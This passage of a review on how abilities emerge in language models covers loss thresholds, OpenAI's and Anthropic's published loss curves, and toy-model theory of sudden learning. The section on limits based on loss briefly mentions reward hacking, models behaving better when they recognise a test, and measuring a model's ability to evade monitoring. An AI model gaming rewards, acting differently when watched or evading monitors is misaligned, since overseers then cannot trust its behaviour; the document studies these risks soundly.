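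On four-option questions, a model can halve its Brier score without getting better at picking the right answer, just by learning to spread its probability evenly. A model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time, with an error of 0, and otherwise has an error of 2, so its Brier score is 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. In the long runs, the Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it got no better than the 0.75 of an even guess. Du and colleagues argue that the same effect may account for part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they switched to the Brier score and the jumps disappeared.

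This is good evidence that the bend on the exams is real. It doesn't extend to GSM8K, where the only metric was exact match on the final answer, so the late rise there may come from needing to get several steps right in a row.

### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Du and colleagues kept the text, the tokenizer and the design fixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on several different bodies of text, and the picture was much less tidy. Their test was whether the score y follows

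y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

with x the loss on held-out text and a, b and c fitted constants. As the previous section reported, only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) did. The remaining 28 don't all count against a loss threshold, however. A task that stays at chance and then climbs also fails this test, and Lourie and colleagues filed such tasks under "breakthrough" scaling. A task with no visible trend may only have been tested over too narrow a range of loss, which is what happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one of the two collections of models they compared. The real counterexamples are the tasks on which scores fell, or rose and fell, as the loss improved.

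The comparison also depends on which held-out text is used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, lay on the same curve when researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code instead, the C4 models seemed far better than RedPajama models with the same loss, probably because models trained on C4 predict code badly compared with their general ability. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the held-out text reversed which collection looked better. Reports of a loss threshold therefore need to name the text used to measure loss.

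Loss predicts capabilities much more reliably when models are trained on the same text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their size, training settings, design or tokenizer differ. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it in their own experiments. Forecasters can sometimes predict accuracy without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law links the training budget directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed.

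Pretraining loss is an average over all the text, and one skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 2.0 to 0.5. The average falls by only 0.0015, so a sharp change in the skill can be invisible on the loss curve. The average also can't show in advance which skills will change at which loss, so someone has to test each skill in models on both sides of the threshold.

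### The loss trends of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss to govern the development of the strongest models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most of modern AI's capabilities come from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

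OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast is much less specific than the bend at 2.2 because it isn't tied to a scored test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

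The trend has a clear break in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change.

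On 4 December, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the detailed figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 had 0.279, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has 0.237. An internal model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

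None of these numbers can be compared with OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. To allow comparison, Du and colleagues had suggested testing every model on one public text and correcting for the size of its vocabulary.

Loss has a clear advantage over computation, the measure used in several current laws. California and New York both define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that better training methods have improved models so quickly that total computation is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss.

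### GPT-4o and o3

To show what loss leaves out, Kaplan compared it with a capability index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic runs its own version with some internal tests added. The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its standard form, a model with ability C taking a test of difficulty D has an expected score of

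1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D))),

where k is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A fitting program estimates every C and D together from a table of results. The table can have gaps, so two models can get comparable values of C without having taken all the same tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains. The units are arbitrary. A gap of 20 points has nothing to do with 20% of questions.

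| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. That is more than the 16 points between Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, and its strongest internal model of November. The difference in loss is too small to explain the 22-point gap. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the index by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to less than one point.

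Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. In this later stage, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the training program reinforces successful attempts. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it can't reflect any of the resulting improvement. On a graph of capability against loss, o3 would sit almost directly above GPT-4o, and no single curve could pass through both.

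This means the loss threshold Du and colleagues reported holds only for models that have had the same later training, or none. It doesn't refute their result, since they tested models straight after pretraining and warned that later training on instructions could raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Snell and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale, when finetuning let models show a skill at a higher loss than prompting did.

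Loss and capability scores have also improved at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was then still falling at its old, slow rate. When the loss curve steepened in 2026, the index did not speed up as much, according to METR's analysis as reported by 机器之心.

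### Three drawbacks of a limit on loss

Kaplan's first objection to a limit follows from the table. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or measure loss on text in an unfamiliar format. The model might be just as capable after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Lowering a capability index is harder because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

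Kaplan's third argument concerns safety and has weaker evidence. If regulators or agreements capped only pretraining, developers would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, or move ordinary text prediction into the later stage. Kaplan considers this route more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and links some recent incidents to faulty ones. It also compared four models given the same later training. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of that.

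A serious counterargument is that a stronger pretrained model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves human monitors less to read. OpenAI has found that the number of such problems grows as loss falls, and Kaplan accepts this. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the balance of risks, and the audit scores don't test it.

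Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking three other things: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work humans still oversee. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a developer would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. This would close the gap that let o3 through. But a capability index is an average over tests, as loss is an average over tokens, so it can rise without showing which skill improved. Of Kaplan's measures, the tests of evading monitoring come closest to tracking a single skill.

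## Theory and small networks trained on constructed tasks

Pretraining loss can hide a sudden change in a single skill. Researchers can avoid this by studying networks so small, or tasks so simple, that they know exactly what there is to learn. Sometimes they can write the whole learning curve as a formula. In other cases they can measure how much of the solution a network has found while its score is still at chance.

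### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the simplest useful case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). Their network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, joined by two tables of weights (the adjustable parameters). It is linear, meaning each layer only adds up multiples of the numbers it receives. Their later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), uses the same design to model how children learn about living things. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as "can fly".

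A standard method, the singular value decomposition, splits the links between items and properties into independent patterns. One pattern separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish. Each has a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it accounts for. For a single pattern, the network behaves like a chain of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and their product a = w₁w₂ is the strength learned so far. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the other weight:

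τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a),

where t is training time and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow at the start because a is small, and slow at the end because the error s − a is small. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)).

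This is a logistic curve with a floor of zero, a ceiling of s and a rate of 2s/τ, except that the horizontal axis is training time itself and not its logarithm. To find when the pattern is half learned, set a = s/2. The denominator must then equal 2, so (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ) = 1, and taking logarithms gives

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

| Strength s | Starting value a₀ | Half learned at | Time from 10% to 90% learned |
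|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.33τ | 0.73τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ | 2.20τ |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 2.49τ | 0.73τ |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91τ | 2.20τ |

The weaker pattern comes later and climbs more slowly. Making the starting value a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the wait before the climb but doesn't change how long the climb takes. On a graph of the whole run, the curve therefore looks more like a step, even though training makes only small, continuous adjustments throughout.

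Because s sets the ceiling, rate and onset date of a pattern's learning curve, anyone who knows a₀ and τ can reconstruct the whole curve from the onset date. A single date is not enough when a score depends on several patterns. For example, suppose a data set has one bird and one fish, and the network is asked whether a salmon can fly. When it has learned to tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, it gives both animals the average of their properties, so its answer rises to about one half. The answer falls back to zero as the network learns the bird–fish pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The data never change, so a rise and fall in a learning curve need not mean that training went wrong.

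The shape of the curve also depends on the network. Without the hidden layer, the equation becomes τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the learned strength. Starting from zero, b rises fastest at the beginning and reaches half of s at 0.69τ, whatever the value of s. The curve has no plateau, the network learns all the patterns at the same time, and no answer rises and then falls. The two networks can still represent the same functions, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one.

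The formula requires small initial weights, a small learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. These are strong assumptions for a language model, but the formula still shows that gradual training can produce a late and fairly sudden rise.

### Plateaus and saddle points

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to other architectures. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but a lower loss is available nearby. The linear network has one where all its weights are zero, because each weight's update is proportional to another weight. A network that starts close to a saddle point moves away very slowly, so its loss curve shows a plateau.

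Large networks contain the saddle points of smaller ones. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has been trained to the best solution it can represent. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero gives a larger network that computes the same function and, in many designs, also has a gradient of zero. A large network can also behave like a small one along routes between these points. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one unit.

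Training can therefore proceed in stages. The network approaches the best solution available with one effective unit and stalls. Then another unit comes into use, and the network improves quickly before stalling again. Depending on the network's design, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. A convolutional kernel is a small filter that image networks apply across a picture, and an attention head is the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens each position draws on. The early solutions are simple in the sense that a smaller network could represent them.

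Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why units come into use one at a time. In linear networks, it happens because the network learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, it happens because the starting weights differ and each weight grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. For example, if v grows as dv/dt = v², then v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). Two weights that start at 0.010 and 0.009 reach 1.0 and 0.083 at t = 99, so the larger weight goes from 11% larger to about twelve times as large.

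The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding units hardly changed the loss curve of a linear network, but it shortened the plateaus in a network with simplified attention, because the best starting values lie closer together with more units. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the initial one in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention network.

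Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and networks with large enough starting weights generally show no stages. Changing the starting weights can therefore turn a stage-like curve into a smooth one on the same task. Networks with the common tanh activation function probably don't show stages in general either. The mathematical account of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. For deeper ones, Zhang and colleagues have simulations and a conjecture.

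### Many sudden skills and one smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a language model's loss declines smoothly, even if skills arrive in jumps, because the loss is an average over a very large number of small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, it learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which the quanta are needed follows a power law.

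In symbols, the k-th most common quantum is needed on a fraction pₖ of examples, with pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive α. Each missing quantum adds a fixed amount to the loss on the examples that need it. After the network has learned the first n, the loss that remains above the minimum is proportional to

Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is roughly n^−α / α.

This is a smooth power law in n, even though each term disappears abruptly. To turn n into training time, suppose the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T·n^(α+1), so after S steps the remaining loss is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 25 times as many steps and cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 2.5.

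The assumption about learning time resembles the result for linear networks, where the time to learn a pattern is proportional to 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) combines the two by using the dynamics of a two-layer linear network to model skills that occur at different frequencies.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network receives a string of bits and has to give the parity of a few of them without being told which ones. Their version had 500 such tasks, each with its own three bits out of 100, and extra bits in the input indicated which task applied. With α set to 0.4, the 100th task was about 630 times rarer than the first.

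The loss on each task plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. Similarly, when network width or training set size was varied, networks succeeded at each task only above a rough threshold.

A threshold suits these tasks very well because each curve is close to a step, so the time of its onset describes almost all of it. We would learn far more about the network from the 500 onset times than from the smooth average. The experiment proves that a power law in the loss can come from skills that are learned suddenly. It doesn't show that language is made of such skills, because Michaud and colleagues chose the task frequencies and built each task to be indivisible.

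### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency alone can't determine the order in which a network learns skills if one skill makes another easier to learn. For example, a network that can already square a number can learn x⁸ more easily than one that starts from nothing. To account for this, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often examples require it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned.

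The experiments began with 64 separate parity tasks of equal difficulty but unequal frequency. The more common tasks were learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in loss on a typical single task.

A second experiment had 32 tasks that each used NAND to combine two parities, one private to the task and one shared with the others. NAND gives 0 only if both parities are 1. Minniti and colleagues show a task whose loss fell to about half a bit, paused there, and later fell to zero. Half a bit is the expected loss for a network that has learned only one of the two parities, because the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and a coin flip when it is 1. Accuracy would have missed this partial learning, since such a network can get at most 75% of answers right, the same as always answering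 1.

| What the network has learned | Best possible loss | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither parity | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| The private parity | 0.50 bits | 75% |
| Both parities | 0 bits | 100% |

Before the network has learned either parity, its best strategy is to always answer 1, which is correct 75% of the time. Once it has learned the private parity, it can always answer correctly when that parity is 0, but it has only a 50% chance of being correct in the other half of cases, so its overall accuracy is still 75%. An accuracy threshold of 90% would therefore give this skill a single onset, although the network learned it in two steps that may be far apart.

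The order of learning also depended on the mixture of training examples. In a two-level version, where "child" tasks build on "parent" tasks, networks learned the parents first when the children were only 1.1 times as frequent as the parents. When the children were five times as frequent, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent. An order of onset found with one mixture may therefore not hold for another.

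Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a task that wasn't designed to contain them. They trained a three-layer transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) to write numbers such as 123 in English words, using 300 examples. From its checkpoints they extracted 13 candidate quanta. Three had formed almost completely by the first saved checkpoint, and the others formed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. A model rebuilt from these units chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. This is encouraging, but the extraction method treats each unit as either needed or not needed on a given example, so it can show that a description in discrete units works fairly well but can't rule out intermediate states in the network. Number names also follow a short, known procedure, and Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the method on ordinary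 text.

### Progress while the score stays flat

Parity is also useful because partial knowledge of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who knows two of the three relevant bits still can't do better than guessing, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. A network that has almost found the right bits can therefore score the same as one that has just begun training.

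Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied what happens during this wait. They trained several kinds of network on sparse parity, and the training curves stayed flat and then changed abruptly. In small cases with k relevant bits out of n, the number of training steps was on the order of n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to a known lower limit for a broad class of learning methods. Blind search, in which training moves at random until it finds the right bits, could explain a long wait, since there are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100.

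Their mathematical analysis rules out this explanation. On average over the data, the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits than for the others, and training amplifies the difference step by step. The network therefore makes continual progress that doesn't show up in its error rate or its loss. Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended continuous scores to uncover gradual improvement, but here the loss, which is continuous, is flat too. The distinction matters when deciding whether to continue training, because a network halfway through the wait is closer to a solution than at the start, which would not be true under blind search. A researcher who knew which internal quantity to measure could see this progress.

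In 2022, Power and colleagues reported a related effect called grokking. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly while still failing on held-out examples of the same task, and starts to succeed on those only after many more passes through the same data. The learning curves for training and held-out examples can therefore start to improve at very different times. In the parity experiments, by contrast, the training loss itself drops late.

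Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly how a small transformer solves modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, the network takes inputs a and b and computes

cos(ω(a + b − c))

for every possible answer c, at several fixed frequencies ω. On a clock with 113 hours, ω is a multiple of 2π/113. For 60 + 70 the correct answer is 17, because 130 − 17 is exactly one full turn of 113. The cosine is then 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer such as 18 can come very close to 1 at one frequency but not at all of them, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

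Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They found three continuous phases: the network memorises its training examples, the general algorithm forms in the weights, and training then removes the memorised solution. The held-out score rises during the last phase because the memorised solution had been interfering with the general one.

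The network therefore built the components of the general algorithm before the onset date on held-out examples. At onset, those components became able to determine the output. But measures like these need a full account of how the network solves the task, and the account for modular addition depends on trigonometry that other tasks don't share.

### Linear maps: how sparsity affects the curve

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined the attention heads of transformers to find the cause of sudden learning. They built two tasks where they knew which positions the model had to attend to.

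In the linear-map task, the model reads a string of S random bits and then has to predict S more, each the parity of s bits from the original string. A table A, fixed throughout a run, specifies which s bits determine each output. The model has to attend to the right positions and then compute their parity. The main experiment used a one-layer transformer with eight heads, S = 16 and s = 3.

The total loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops. When the researchers separated the loss by output bit, they found that each drop came from the model learning to predict one bit it had previously guessed. For the bit they examined most closely, two heads attended almost evenly to the whole string at step 2,500. By step 3,000, the two heads together concentrated their attention on the correct positions for that bit.

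Every output bit appears in every example, so frequency can't explain the order in which the model learned the bits. The order and timing changed with the random seed. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that small differences in starting weights determine which unit grows first in models with simplified attention, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same here.

Baherwani and colleagues then varied s for strings of three lengths. The middle column below gives the number of ways to choose half the positions, which is the maximum for each length.

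| String length S | Ways to choose S/2 positions | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | Learned for every s |
| 16 | 12,870 | Hardest when s is about 8 |
| 32 | 601,080,390 | Almost never learned, except for s = 1 and s = 32 |

Very sparse and very dense patterns are easier than those in between. A plausible reason is that they have fewer candidates, as there are only 32 ways to choose one position out of 32 and one way to choose all of them. But this can't be the only reason, because choosing 2 positions out of 32 gives fewer candidates (496) than choosing 3 out of 16 (560), yet models generally failed on the longer string.

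Finally, the researchers added a multiple of the table A to each head's attention scores, so that the heads favoured the correct positions from the start. The plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With S = 16 and s = 8, it finished in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the added term it had made almost no progress in 10,000.

Some gain was inevitable because the help removed part of the problem. The remaining part, computing a parity, was easy and caused no plateau of its own, so the delay must have come from finding the right positions.

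### Cellular automata: how context length affects the curve

In the second task, a four-layer model read sequences of 16 successive rows from a cellular automaton. Each row had S cells, and each cell had one of four colours. A lookup table determined a cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model had to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 tables applied.

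The attention pattern is simple here because the relevant cells are always three neighbours in the previous row. Lengthening the rows leaves the rule unchanged but puts those cells further back among more irrelevant ones. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly from the start. As S increased towards 256, the loss plateaued for longer and then dropped more steeply. At S = 512, no model made progress within 10,000 steps.

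The same family of tasks produced smooth curves, abrupt curves and curves that stayed flat, and the researchers deliberately varied only the length of the context. Because they kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, longer contexts also meant fewer examples in each step. But when they supplied the correct attention pattern at S = 512, the model began learning immediately with the same batches, so a shortage of examples can't account for the plateau.

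They counted the plateau as ending at the first step where the loss fell below 1.3. An even guess among four colours has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, so this threshold marks the first small improvement over guessing. An onset date is sensible here because the question was how long the model trains before learning anything. The plateau grew multiplicatively with S, but it lasted about 100 steps at every length when they supplied the attention pattern.

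Using more lookup tables, adding colours or applying the rule repeatedly could make the task harder to finish learning, but barely changed the length of the plateau unless it made the task unlearnable. Adding rows to the sequence usually lengthened the plateau. Very short sequences could also slow learning, because they contain too little evidence about which table applies.

The design of the model mattered as much as the task, and in different ways for the two tasks:

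- **More attention heads** lowered the final loss on both. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is a separate attempt at finding the pattern. Splitting a fixed width into 128 tiny heads worked well on the linear map but slowed learning on the automaton, where a head also needs room to store information about the rule.
- **More layers** helped on the automaton and hurt on the linear map, which models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps.
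- **MLP-Mixer**, a design that replaces attention with a fixed, learned way of mixing positions, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. It did worse on the automaton, probably because it has to learn the three-cell window separately at every position.

In the sweeps over sparsity and row length, each curve is an average over three seeds. Averaging smooths the curve when the drops occur at different times, so the individual runs were probably at least as abrupt as the published curves.

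### From constructed tasks to text

Unlike comparisons of finished models, these experiments establish causes, because the researchers changed one thing, the row length or the attention scores, and the plateau appeared or disappeared. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar effect in Pythia by copying attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. But both constructed tasks require attention to fixed positions, while language often requires attention to earlier words based on their content. Each task also has a single correct solution. For most abilities tested in language models, nobody knows how many parts the solution has or whether a model must learn them all before its score rises.

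Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens to find out how often language behaves like their parity tasks. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more typically it dropped at several. They call tokens of the second kind polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that predicting them draws on many quanta.

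That explanation is hard to test, because enough small steps will fit any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that some of the sharp drops may be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

Their more direct evidence comes from grouping tokens by the gradient each produces, on the assumption that tokens with similar gradients rely on the same skill. For the smallest Pythia model, this gave many recognisable groups, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

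In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for delayed generalization in models trained on ordinary web text. Pretraining has no set of held-out grammar questions, so they constructed one from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. From each pair they took the shortest phrases containing the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the training text, they counted the pair as exposed.

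They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They used three seeds for the 60-million-parameter model. The lag is the number of steps between when accuracy reaches 80% on the exposed pairs and when it does on the unexposed pairs.

| Grammar test | Lag in steps | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
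| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences beginning with "there" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

Muckatira and colleagues tested whether the lag was significant by randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. The random groups rarely produced a lag that long. The difference in probability between the two sentences generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement isn't just due to pass-or-fail scoring. The overall training loss fell smoothly, with no visible change when each kind of grammar improved.

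The selection of tests limits how far the result generalizes. BLiMP has 67 sets of pairs. Muckatira and colleagues removed 19 that were easy for the models from the start and 27 on which the models never reached 80%. Further requirements left six, and the main analysis then dropped the one that showed no lag. The lag therefore appeared in five of six tests, all chosen because the models crossed the threshold at a time that suited the analysis.

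The cause of the lag is also uncertain. Phrases that occur in the training text are likely to contain more common words, and a model should do better on common words early in training whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Random regrouping doesn't control for this. A pair also counts as exposed if either of its phrases appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if only the ungrammatical one appeared or the model had already passed 80%. Unlike the networks Power and colleagues studied, these models didn't first fit a small training set through many repetitions. The lag is good evidence that grammar improves earlier on some sentences than on others, but it only weakly supports the idea that the models memorised phrases first and learned the rule later.

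## The same training run repeated with different random seeds

In Muckatira and colleagues' grammar experiments, the lag on one test was 300 steps with one seed and 900 with another. Most of the comparisons between model sizes described so far used a single run per size, so they mix the effect of size with random variation between runs. Researchers can separate the two only by training the same model again with different seeds.

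### One run per size

Suppose that a run either learns a task and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%, and that larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| C | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| D (largest) | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The probability of success rises by 20 points with each increase in size, but someone who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes after it. In 43% of those cases the jump is between B and C, and otherwise it is one size earlier or later. There is a 39% chance that the score drops at least once as size increases. In the remaining cases, the score is the same at every size.

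Using the same seed number for every model size does not help, because the starting weights that a seed generates for one size have no meaningful relation to those it generates for another (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*).

### Addition with 200 seeds per size

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers from the units digit up, and labels in the prompts showed which digits line up. One set of models had 1 to 12 layers with eight attention heads in each, and the other had six layers with 1 to 12 heads in each. The researchers trained each size of model with 200 random seeds.

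At the smallest size, every run failed on the longer sums. At many of the larger sizes, scores were bimodal, with one group of runs scoring high and the other low. Scores rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, although the training data and settings were the same.

The most common result leapt at a certain size, much like the published graphs of emergent abilities. The average over seeds rose more smoothly. So did the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score within that successful group. The average over all runs combines the last two:

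average = p · s + (1 − p) · f,

where p is the share of successes, s is the average score of a success and f is the average score of a failure. When s is high and f is near zero, the most common result switches from failure to success at around p = ½, even if p itself changes slowly.

The one real break came at 3 layers or 2 heads, where successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes to be the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs at these sizes still failed. The boundary for layers may be less exact, since their appendix lists 2-layer models among those with the most clearly divided scores. There are therefore two thresholds, the smallest size that can learn the task and the size at which a typical run does. Wei and colleagues' idea that an ability needs a certain scale may hold for the first threshold, but a graph with one run per size is more likely to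 show something near the second.

A second task, counting from one number to another, shows how an average over all runs can mislead about the effect of network size. As the networks became wider, average accuracy on long sequences fell and then rose again. Among successful runs, defined here as those above 50% accuracy, the average improved throughout. The overall average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

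### Two groups under a continuous score

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring rules implies that exact match could have exaggerated the split between the groups, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models with a continuous error measure. For each sum, they measured the model's loss on each digit of the answer given the correct preceding digits, and kept only the largest loss. They averaged these largest losses over all the sums. Averaging over the digits would have hidden the failures, because a model can get nearly every digit right and still fail on one.

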